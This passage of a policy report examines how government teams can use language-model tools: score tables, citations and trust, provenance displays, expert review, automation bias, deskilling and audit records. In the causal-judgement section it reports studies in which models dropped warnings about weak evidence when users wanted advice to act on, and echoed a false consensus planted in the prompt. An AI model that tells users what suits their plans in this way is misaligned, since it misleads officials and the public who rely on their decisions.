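The first two figures do not differ significantly. This suggests that the risk in a policy table comes from mixing formats, such as putting a cost in pounds beside a sentence about fairness. An analyst could avoid this by putting everything in words or by giving fairness a number too, though the second option requires someone to decide what the number means.

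### Readers may not notice what a score measures

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the label on a score affects how people use it. Participants saw a question about a picture, an AI model's answer and the model's explanation, but not the picture. They had to judge whether the answer was right, much like an official reading a summary of documents they haven't opened.

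Some participants also saw a score for the quality of the explanation. The most useful score combined whether the details in the explanation were in the picture with whether the explanation ruled out other answers. On one set of questions, it raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced their belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points. A score can therefore help people if it has a sound basis.

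The researchers then kept the numbers but changed the labels, showing one measure under the other's name or calling it simply the AI's confidence. Accuracy and over-reliance barely changed. He and colleagues conclude that participants responded to the numbers, not the labels. Each condition had only 30 participants, so the study could have missed a small effect of the label.

If policy readers behave the same way, someone who sees "fairness: 4" will take in the 4 and think little about how fairness was measured. This is a guess, because the experiment's labels described the quality of an explanation, which is less familiar to most people than cost or fairness.

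### An example: three housing options

Suppose an analyst asks a language model to score three ways of housing more people from 1 to 10 on cost, speed and fairness, where 10 is best. The analyst then calculates two totals for each option, using slightly different weights. All the figures here are invented.

| Option | Cost | Speed | Fairness | Total: cost 40%, speed 30%, fairness 30% | Total: cost 30%, speed 30%, fairness 40% |
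|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert empty offices | 8 | 7 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Subsidise private rents | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Build council homes | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

With the first weights, office conversion scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.5 and comes first. Moving four percentage points of weight from cost to fairness puts council homes first, and moving ten reverses the whole ranking. Few ministers could give strong reasons for weighting cost at 40% rather than 36%, yet that choice determines which option comes first.

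The ranking is just as sensitive to the scores. If office conversion scored 7 for cost instead of 8, its total under the first weights would be 6.1, and it would fall from first place to last. A language model's answers vary, so asking the same question again might produce that 7.

The table also does not show where each score came from. The 8 for cost might come from a surveyor's estimate in the uploaded documents, the 7 for speed might be based on one pilot scheme in another city, and the 4 for fairness might have no source at all, but all three look the same in the table. "Fair" is not defined either, and could mean fair to people on the waiting list, to existing tenants or to taxpayers. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about office conversion and still score its fairness at 3 and 8.

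Adding up the scores also assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Office conversion leads the first ranking despite its 4 for fairness. If the minister regards anything below 5 as unacceptable, office conversion shouldn't be in the ranking at all. A prose briefing could hide the same assumptions, but its author would at least have to explain why office conversion came first, and a reader could dispute the explanation.

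### Citations that few people check

Citations seem to solve the problem of missing sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants got relevant citations, while others got random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

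Participants' average trust was 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking.

Ding and colleagues also report that trust was about 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. People noticing the difference doesn't easily explain this gap, because the two kinds looked identical to anyone who didn't check. Much of it may be due to chance differences between the groups, especially as the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

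When participants checked a random citation, their average trust in the answer was 7.55, not significantly different from trust in answers with no citations. An irrelevant citation therefore seems to stop raising trust once somebody looks at it. But sceptical people are probably more likely to look, so some participants may have checked because they already trusted the answer less. Finding an irrelevant citation did not significantly lower people's trust in later answers.

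In this experiment, the researchers found even the relevant citations by putting each finished answer into a search engine and taking the top results. These links may support a claim in the answer, but the answer wasn't based on them.

A larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The topics included policy questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and whether higher taxes on the wealthy raise revenue. Reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people with less education, so it may be weaker among policy analysts.

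These two experiments measured trust, which is a poor guide to whether people catch errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured directly whether people catch errors. They gave 308 people factual questions, chosen because most people get them wrong, along with a chatbot's answer that was sometimes wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources and some with both. Each question had only two possible answers, so the results convert directly into the rates at which people caught wrong answers and overrode correct ones.

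| What came with the chatbot's answer | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Sources made people more likely to accept the chatbot's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Explanations made people agree with it more whether it was right or wrong. With both sources and explanations, they caught few more errors than with neither. Participants clicked on a source in only about a quarter of cases, but 45 wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the sources.

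The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and generally accurate, so anyone who read them had a good chance of finding the right answer. This explains why the findings about citations seem to conflict. A citation raises trust even when the source is poor, but it improves accuracy only if the source is useful and the reader reads it. Even with these good sources, participants accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

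### Passages from the source or an explanation from the model?

Since readers seldom open a source, a tool could put the relevant evidence beside each claim. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of doing this for a table that a language model had filled in. They asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 entries drawn from three articles about endangered animals. The entries covered details such as a study's location, main finding and recommended actions. The researchers planted errors so that on average 70% of the entries were correct.

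One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that the software matched most closely to the entry by comparing words. The last group saw a language model's explanation of the entry. The final two columns below were calculated for this report from the paper's averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the entries were wrong.

| What participants could see | Seconds per judgement | Entries accepted | Judgements correct | Wrong entries spotted | Correct entries rejected |
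|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 41% | about 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so an agency that measured nothing else might choose the explanations because they were fastest. But people with explanations missed more than half of the errors and were just as confident as everyone else. Their overall accuracy was similar because they rejected hardly any correct entries. For a policy team, accepting an error is worse than rejecting a correct entry, because the error goes into the briefing, while a wrong rejection usually means another look at the source. Passages are therefore the better choice for most purposes.

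The researchers instructed the model to justify each entry but told participants that a different AI would check it. This put the explanations at a disadvantage, and a model instructed to look for faults might have helped more.

All three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts, such as a location. On entries that combined several points, such as the main finding, people with the full article did significantly better than those with explanations. They also scored somewhat higher than those with passages, though this difference could be due to chance. Policy tables contain many entries that combine points, so an analyst may still need to read the document before accepting "evidence of effectiveness: strong".

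### Showing how the tool reached a figure

Source passages are little help when a tool has calculated a figure from raw data. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses records of visits to a website. When users move the mouse over a figure, they see each step behind it, such as which visitors the software selected and what it counted. The researchers compared this display with computer code and with no explanation in two experiments, each with 90 participants who did some data analysis at work.

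In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong. One presented a percentage for all ages as if it were for people aged 45 to 70, a mistake that would be easy to make with data on benefit claims or hospital admissions. Participants rated each claim from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Wrong claims averaged 1.63 with no explanation, 0.03 with code and −2.17 with the linked steps. Correct claims averaged 1.11, 2.40 and 2.79 respectively.

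These differences are large, but the display also marked the errors in red, so participants didn't have to discover for themselves that an age filter was missing. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of showing the steps from the benefit of error warnings that were always right. No real tool can offer such warnings. Law and colleagues also caution that they measured how accurate the claims seemed to people, not whether people made better decisions.

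The study with participants most like policy analysts, *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), had a less encouraging result. It tested a provenance display on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. The software broke each AI answer and its source papers into separate claims, then showed which claims in the answer had no support and which claims in the papers the answer had left out. Participants used this display for one editing task and ordinary citations for another.

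The display lowered participants' trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of the AI-written draft. On a scale where 1 means no changes, the similarity between the draft and their final text was 0.75 with the display and 0.73 with ordinary citations. More than half mentioned lack of time, as they had about 20 minutes per task and the software was slow. One wrote that the time limit had made them depend on the AI more.

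The measure counts changed words, so it can't show whether people fixed the claims that mattered. The sample was also small, and the researchers excluded another 12 people, some of whom had rushed the tasks. Still, the result fits what happens in busy offices, where people can doubt an output but lack the time to correct it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also found that people considered the more detailed display harder to use, so adding evidence to the screen has a drawback.

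### The case for fixed fields

Agencies still have good reasons to use tables and templates rather than prose. A paragraph can omit the legal risk of one option without anyone noticing, but in a table with a column for legal risk, the omission leaves an empty cell. A template also makes the tool answer the same questions about every option, so that a favoured option doesn't get much more space than its rival.

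Fixed fields also divide the checking into small tasks. Irons and colleagues' participants took less than a minute per entry on average, even with the full article. A team could give the cost column to an economist and the legal column to a lawyer. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) describes a method that scores how likely each field is to be correct, so that reviewers can start with the doubtful ones. Prose needs extra processing first. For NASA's participants, for example, the software split each answer into claims.

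These are good reasons, but the experiments support the one about omissions least. A table exposes an omission only if the tool leaves the cell empty, and a language model will often fill it with something plausible. Irons and colleagues used only fields for which all three articles had information, so they didn't test whether people notice an invented entry when the source doesn't give the information. A table also doesn't show when a whole column is missing. The housing table looks complete because every cell is full, but it has no column for whether converted offices would be safe to live in.

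Fixed fields are probably most useful for facts that a reviewer can look up, such as a cost estimate, a date or the law that permits an option. For a judgement such as whether an option is fair, the reasoning matters more than the score, and an analyst can't check that reasoning unless it is written out in at least a few sentences.

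## What should the tool do, and what should be left to domain experts?

An agency can divide the work between a decision-support tool and a domain expert in four main ways:

- The tool drafts and the expert reviews.
- The expert judges first and the tool gives a second opinion.
- The tool only finds and organises evidence.
- The tool handles defined cases alone and refers the rest to people.

No research team appears to have compared all four on the same task. But separate studies suggest that a policy unit should use the tool to find, sort and summarise material that an expert can check against a source. Experts should keep control of any claim about what a policy will cause. Ministers, rather than the tool or the expert, should decide how much each goal matters.

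### The tool drafts and the expert reviews

This arrangement saves the most time when drafting is slow and checking is quick. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar arrangement with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland. Some staff answered questions about insurers' solvency reports, which can run to about 100 pages, and others about a large insurance dataset. In each task, a random half could use an application built on the language model GPT-4o, and many of them edited its answers before submitting.

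On the documents task, the group with the tool scored an average of 2.21 out of 4, 17% more than the 1.89 scored by the group without it, and finished in 33 minutes instead of 50. On the data task, the group with the tool scored 12% lower (32.3 out of 40 against 36.5) and saved no time.

The gain in quality may partly reflect the wording of the questions. On two of them, between a quarter and a third of the group without the tool wrote little more than "yes" or "no" and scored 0 or 1, while the tool generally supplied more detail. Staff also chose their own task, so the data task attracted people already good with data. About a quarter of participants dropped out. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and later models handle data much better, so the loss on the data task may well have disappeared.

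Some policy drafting consists of filling in forms. The OECD and the European Commission maintain a database of science and innovation policies, and national experts complete a survey for it. Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026), in *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, had GPT-4o complete the survey from web pages about 845 policies in six countries. They report 84–95% agreement with the experts on three structured fields: the type of policy instrument, the groups it targets and its theme.

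That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it is the share of policies for which the model and the expert had at least one label in common. The model assigned 2,336 labels for policy instruments and the experts assigned 1,281, which makes a match more likely. Some of the extra labels may be correct ones that the experts left out, but the only check on them came from a second copy of GPT-4o.

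The model did worse when it had to describe a policy's objectives in its own words. GPT-4o, again used as the judge, found no overlap between the model's answer and the expert's in 36% of cases. The model tended to list the steps for carrying out a policy where the expert gave its broader aim. A reviewer can correct a label in seconds but has to supply the policy's purpose from their own knowledge.

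### When does review make the result more accurate?

Human review improves on the tool alone when the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. If the tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of its correct outputs, this requires (1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*, or equivalently *a* < *c*/(*c* + *w*). For example, a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs improves on the tool only if its accuracy is below 0.40/0.45, or about 89%.

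| Tool's accuracy alone | Gained from corrected errors | Lost from spoiled right answers | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 points | 3.5 points | 78.5% |
| 85% | 6 points | 4.25 points | 86.75% |
| 95% | 2 points | 4.75 points | 92.25% |

The same reviewer is useful with a mediocre tool and harmful with a very good one. In practice, the reviewer's catch and override rates would probably change with the tool. A better tool's remaining errors are likely to be subtler, so the reviewer would catch a smaller share of them, but a reviewer who knows the tool is good may also override it less often.

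An agency should also compare the result with the accuracy of an expert working alone. If an expert raises a tool's accuracy from 70% to 78.5% but would have been right 85% of the time without it, using the tool has made the decisions less accurate.

The calculation so far counts every error equally. Suppose the tool sometimes refuses benefits to people who qualify, and the reviewer sometimes approves a claim that should fail. If each error the reviewer corrects does *r* times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduces, the limit becomes *rc*/(*rc* + *w*). With *r* = 3 and the same reviewer, the limit rises from 89% to 96%, so reviewing the 95% tool becomes worthwhile even though review lowers the number of correct decisions. Somebody has to choose *r* by making a judgement about people's interests, because it can't be calculated from accuracy data.

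### The expert judges first

An expert who reaches a view before seeing the tool's answer can't anchor on it, and any disagreement shows which answers to recheck. Suppose an expert and a tool each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 70, only the expert is right on 8, only the tool on 17, and neither on 5. The expert alone scores 78 and the tool alone 87.

The expert now has 25 disagreements to reconsider, and must settle more than 17 of them correctly for the joint score to beat the tool's. Settling 20 correctly brings the joint score to 90, better than either alone. Tossing a coin for each gives 82.5 on average, worse than using the tool alone. Reviewing the disagreements doesn't reveal the 5 errors that the expert and the tool share.

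Medical trials suggest that people find this hard. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. Physicians with access could consult the model whenever they liked, so the trial didn't strictly test judging first. They may have gained little because they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test this. A later trial of GPT-4 did find a modest improvement in physicians' performance, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

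Having experts make their own judgement before they see the tool's answer doesn't fully protect against bad advice either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians made a diagnosis before and after seeing a model's answer. When that answer was biased, their second diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help. Some physicians whose diagnosis stayed the same may have rightly ignored the model, so only the diagnoses that got worse are clear evidence of harm.

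The main drawback of judging before seeing the tool's output is that the expert does more work than they would without the tool. An analyst can write down a provisional ranking of three options in a few minutes, but reading 200 consultation responses before opening the tool's summary would defeat the purpose of the summary. Judging first therefore suits the short, consequential judgements at the end of an analysis better than the reading at the start.

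### The tool finds and organises the evidence

In this division of work, the tool returns papers, passages or themes, and the expert draws the conclusions. The strongest support for it comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests AI helps because a clinician can easily inspect a spot the software marked, whereas checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, but it fits policy work, where opening a cited passage is much easier than verifying a recommendation.

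In early 2024, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, compared two evidence reviews for the UK government on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity. One junior researcher worked without AI, and another used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and the research tools Elicit and Consensus. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports the hours each researcher spent.

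| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The tools saved the most time on reading and summarising. They made revision take longer, because the first AI-assisted draft was stilted and the government departments judged it weaker. The two finished reviews were similar in quality, and two of their three conclusions had the same themes.

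Yet the reviews had only 4 studies in common, with 16 only in the unaided review and 18 only in the AI-assisted one. Each review was done by a single researcher, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the tools. Two unaided researchers might also have chosen different studies. The hours are also out of date, since all these tools have improved a good deal. But the low overlap shows how much an evidence review depends on the search, even though searching looks like a clerical task that an expert could safely hand over.

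Language models can also sort public opinion into themes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, gave 11 experienced policy researchers a tool that groups online discussions by theme and supplies example quotations. In sessions of 10–15 minutes, participants found about two more themes on average than with their usual methods. They thought the tool would be most useful at the start of a project, especially on an unfamiliar topic, but gave the quality of the data their lowest rating. The quotations came from the discussion site Reddit, so participants couldn't tell the age, sex or location of the people quoted.

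The team then applied the method to about 5.5 million Reddit posts and 1,058 chatbot-conducted interviews about AI's effects on the economy. They compared the results with themes a researcher had taken by hand from six authoritative reports. The tool recovered many of the reports' themes and added concerns specific to some communities. It can therefore help an analyst notice a concern, but not estimate how many people share it.

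The most serious objection to this arrangement is that experts may stop looking for what the tool missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which ten professional mammogram readers examined 60 cases, first without AI and six weeks later with it. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. They coped much better with false alarms. When the AI wrongly marked healthy cases, they correctly judged them healthy more often than they had without it (39% against 21%). The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, so the overall fall would be smaller in a real clinic.

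If analysts behave similarly, a search tool for policy work should return too many papers rather than too few, because people can discard an irrelevant paper more easily than they can notice a missing one. Analysts would take longer to review the results. The mammogram readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, and 25 seconds on cases with none.

### The tool handles defined cases and refers the rest

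Some tasks are narrow enough for a tool to do without a reviewer. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, an autonomous system detected 87.2% of cases of diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it, and no specialist checked its results at the time. Specialists could then concentrate on the patients it had flagged, and the clinic could avoid promising a review that nobody had time to do.

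If the tool decides 60 of every 100 cases and gets 97% of them right, and experts get 85% of the 40 referred to them right, overall accuracy is 92.2%. But the referred cases are likely to be harder than average. If experts get only 75% of them right, overall accuracy falls to 88.2%. Accuracy also depends on the tool referring the right cases, since nobody reviews the ones it keeps.

How the tool affects the experts' own work matters too. For *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (2025), Hart, Dickinson and colleagues interviewed 37 senior Australian public servants. Many hoped that AI would take over dull, repetitive tasks, but some worried that this would leave staff with only psychologically demanding work.

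Few policy analysis tasks fit this arrangement, because each policy question tends to differ from the last. Sorting consultation responses by topic might. Cole and colleagues found that agreement with experts was highest for clearly defined categories, such as tax relief for companies that invest in research, and lowest for vague ones, such as "public research debates". These results suggest which labels a model could safely assign alone.

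Even then, somebody has to check the results as a whole. Sánchez describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Clinicians had received its alerts throughout, but someone who sees one patient at a time can't easily detect a high error rate.

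### Can a language model judge what a policy will do?

A policy recommendation depends on a causal claim, for example that a subsidy will increase employment. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested four language models on 40 policies whose effects researchers had already measured. Some of those effects contradict what most people would expect. When daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because the fine turned a moral obligation into a price.

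The harder questions had three possible answers: the policy increased something, decreased it or made no significant difference. Guessing would score 33%.

| Model | All questions | Hard questions with a counter-intuitive answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.6% | 43.2% |

GPT-5.2 did far better than the older GPT-4.1, so poor answers to such questions are not a fixed limit of the technology. But Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though it is newer and larger.

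The paper argues that intuition leads the models to wrong answers, but its evidence is mixed. Only eight policies are in the right-hand column, and across all four models the hard questions with obvious answers were no easier than those with counter-intuitive answers (68% correct against 69%). The argument rests mainly on the finding that asking a model to reason step by step raised accuracy by about 27 points on the obvious policies and 14 on the counter-intuitive ones.

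Asking the models the same question ten times and taking the majority answer barely improved accuracy on counter-intuitive policies, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake. Getting the same answer repeatedly therefore does not prove that it is correct. Accuracy on these policies also fell from 70% to 42% when the prompt falsely said that analysts agreed the policy had had no effect. If an analyst tells the model what the department believes, the model may therefore repeat that belief.

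Even GPT-5.2's score doesn't show that a model can predict the effect of a new policy. The test used prominent published studies that were probably in the training data, whereas a minister usually wants advice about a policy that nobody has tried in that exact form.

Newer models may also fail to mention weaknesses in evidence that they can identify. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) on six business findings that didn't establish cause and effect. In one, firms that had adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs, but they may also have differed from other firms in size and industry. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem of this kind.

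Depending on the model, 92–100% of answers were cautious when the prompt asked for an academic examination of cause and effect, but only 7–18% were when it asked for advice to present at a management meeting. Most of those cautious answers came from one scenario, where the user asked how to judge the matter. In the other five, where the user had already decided to act or wanted a case for acting, one answer in 200 was cautious.

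The academic prompt asked directly about causes, so part of this gap comes from the wording of the prompts. But officials usually ask for advice, and they may not think to ask about causes. A single follow-up, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships," greatly increased the share of cautious answers, to 73% for Gemini and 93–100% for the other models.

The scenarios were about business, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers, with the researcher checking a sample of 50. Still, the result suggests that one of the expert's jobs is to ask what else could explain the evidence before asking for a recommendation. Someone without training in the field could paste in the follow-up question, but would find it harder to tell which of the model's objections were serious.

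### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

All four arrangements rely on experts to notice when the tool is wrong. The best-known test of whether they do comes from radiology. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

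| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were more accurate when the tool's suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. The three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so an agency that tested its reviewers only on a tool's correct outputs would not see how much experience matters.

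The fall from 82.3% to 45.5% compares results with correct suggestions to results with wrong ones. The correct suggestions presumably helped, and no group worked without suggestions, so the fall doesn't isolate the harm from wrong advice. Real systems also make far fewer errors than the study's suggestions did, and no patient depended on the ratings.

Training in AI doesn't guarantee protection against its errors either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked on six written cases. Half could consult a language model's normal advice. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

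Reviewers' knowledge of the field probably matters more than their knowledge of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which junior trainees and non-specialists were more likely to agree with an AI's wrong answers. It also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. Experts in the relevant field are therefore the right people to review a tool's work. A policy unit can't assume that a senior name on a briefing means someone has caught the errors, because even a senior economist is a non-specialist when reviewing a legal summary.

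In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. So replacing the tool with a confident colleague wouldn't remove the problem of misleading advice.

### Values, legitimacy and responsibility

Accuracy has a clear meaning when an answer can be right or wrong. Whether a city should accept slower housebuilding in return for fairer allocation has no right or wrong answer, so even a tool that predicted both effects perfectly couldn't decide it. Domain experts have no special authority over that decision either, because a housing economist can estimate how many homes each option would produce but knows no better than anyone else how much fairness is worth.

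In a democracy, the choice of how much weight to give goals such as fairness and cost is legitimate because elected politicians make it and the public can challenge them. The analyst's job is to make that choice visible, for instance by telling the minister that council homes come first if fairness counts for more than cost. If a tool supplies the weights and a reviewer approves the ranking, a political decision may take effect without anyone having decided how much each goal should count.

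Hart and colleagues' interviewees made a similar distinction. They argued that policy work involves ethical decisions that public servants are responsible for, and that many laws require a specific accountable officer to decide. One asked how anyone could delegate this "mosaic of obligations" to generative AI.

Some arrangements are also fairer than others to the staff who are responsible for the decision. An expert who judged the case first can explain the decision in their own terms, but a reviewer who had five minutes to check a 40-page draft may have to answer for reasoning they never followed.

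### The CRAFT principles

Fourie and colleagues offer five principles for using language models in policymaking, whose initials spell CRAFT.

| Principle | What it requires of a policy team |
|---|---|
| Control | Decide what to use the model for, choose the model, data and infrastructure deliberately, and stay able to do the work without it |
| Rigour | Treat output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources, with specialist help where necessary |
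| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision to which the model contributed |
| Fairness | Work out which groups and views the model under-represents, and look for them in other sources |
| Transparency | State where and how the team used the model, in more detail if it affected the substance than if it only improved the language |

Fourie and colleagues give an example of transparency in their own guide by disclosing that a language model helped to collect and synthesise sources, critiqued parts of the text and drafted the table of principles. They claim the argument as their own and say they verified the facts.

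The principles are sensible but untested advice. They also leave open how much the tool should do, since a team could apply them to a tool that drafts whole briefings or to one that only searches. Of the principles, rigour takes the most time to follow, because checking every claim in a long summary against its source could use up the time the summary saved. A team with limited time would do better to check the claims on which the recommendation depends than to check a small sample of all the claims.

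### Will experts keep the skills they need?

Control includes being able to work without the model, which becomes harder if people lose skills they no longer use (deskilling). Sánchez found only one study that measured deskilling directly in physicians using AI. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

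The study had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, so a change in the mix of patients might explain some of the fall. It also can't show whether the effect lasts. Finding growths on a screen is a visual skill, and nobody knows whether the ability to weigh policy evidence would fade as quickly.

van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, describes how deskilling might happen in a profession that relies more on reasoning. Practitioners who see the software's suggestion early get less practice at forming and testing explanations of their own. They may also start to doubt their judgement whenever it differs from the software's. Juniors may never learn to do the work unaided. This is a commentary that borrows much of its evidence from medicine, so it offers a plausible mechanism rather than proof.

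It is hard to decide how much junior staff should use the tool. In the Central Bank of Ireland's trial, people who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier test without AI gained the most from the tool on the documents task. An agency that gives the tool to its weakest analysts will probably get the largest immediate improvement, but those analysts also most need practice doing the work themselves. One of Hart and colleagues' interviewees warned of "learned helplessness" among staff who use these tools without adequate analytical skills.

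The four arrangements probably differ in how much practice they give experts. An expert who judges first exercises the whole skill each time, while a reviewer mostly practises editing. A policy unit could use the tool for most summaries but have junior analysts write some evidence reviews without it, and compare the two. This would take staff time, but agencies need people who can do the work when the tool is unavailable.

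## What must be recorded for an output to be auditable?

Other people can examine an expert's check of a tool's output only if the agency keeps an audit trail. An internal auditor, a judge, a journalist or a colleague who takes over the file might later need that trail.

### Claims, runs and decisions

An agency needs records at three levels: the claim, the run and the decision. A claim is a single statement in the output. A run is one request to the tool and everything the software did in response. A decision is what officials then did with the result.

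| Level | What to record | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Exact wording, source, page or passage, and whether the passage supports the claim | Whether there is evidence for the statement |
| Run | Model version, full prompt, settings, documents retrieved, tools called, date and complete output | What went into the output |
| Decision | Who checked which claims, what they changed and why, who approved the result and where it went | What people did with the output |

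For each claim, the record needs to state whether the cited source supports it fully, partially or not at all, and which person or software made that judgement. For example, a briefing might state that a wage subsidy raises employment and cite an evaluation that found an effect only among people under 25. A link to the evaluation would not show that it supports only a narrower claim. If the tool calculated a figure from data, the record should contain the data and the steps of the calculation instead of a passage from a source.

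Claim records can't reveal an omission, because an omission leaves no claim to check. The run record can help if it lists every document the search returned. When a summary omits an unfavourable evaluation, for example, the list shows whether the search missed it or the model left it out, so the agency can tell whether to fix the search or the summarising.

For each decision, the record should show which claims each person checked. Many agencies would be content with a signature, but a signature doesn't show whether an official checked 6 of 40 claims or all of them.

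### A sample record for one claim

The record below belongs to the earlier example of a policy team comparing ways to house more people. All the details are invented.

| Level | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Wording | "Converting empty offices costs about £60,000 per home." |
| Claim | Source | City evaluation of office conversions, edition of 3 March 2026, page 14 |
| Claim | Passage | "The average cost was £60,000 per home, excluding fire-safety work." |
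| Claim | Support | Partial, because the claim leaves out the exclusion (verdict by the housing economist) |
| Run | Model and settings | Supplier's version of 14 September 2026, temperature 0.2 |
| Run | Prompt | Full text stored, including the developer's standing instructions |
| Run | Documents | 9 retrieved from a library of 212, with a list and a hash for each |
| Run | Tools called | Document search, two queries |
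| Run | Date and output | 2 November 2026, 10:42, complete output stored |
| Decision | Checked by | Housing economist, who opened page 14 |
| Decision | Change | Added "excluding fire-safety work" and lowered the cost score from 8 to 7 |
| Decision | Reason | The law requires the fire-safety work, which adds about £15,000 per home |
| Decision | Use | Paragraph 6 of a briefing to the housing minister, approved by the head of housing policy |

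Temperature is the setting that controls how often the software picks a less probable continuation. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches, so an auditor can confirm that page 14 reads as it did when the economist opened it.

In the earlier example, lowering that one score from 8 to 7 moved office conversion from first place to last. A minister who asks about the new ranking can trace the change to four words on one page.

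### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

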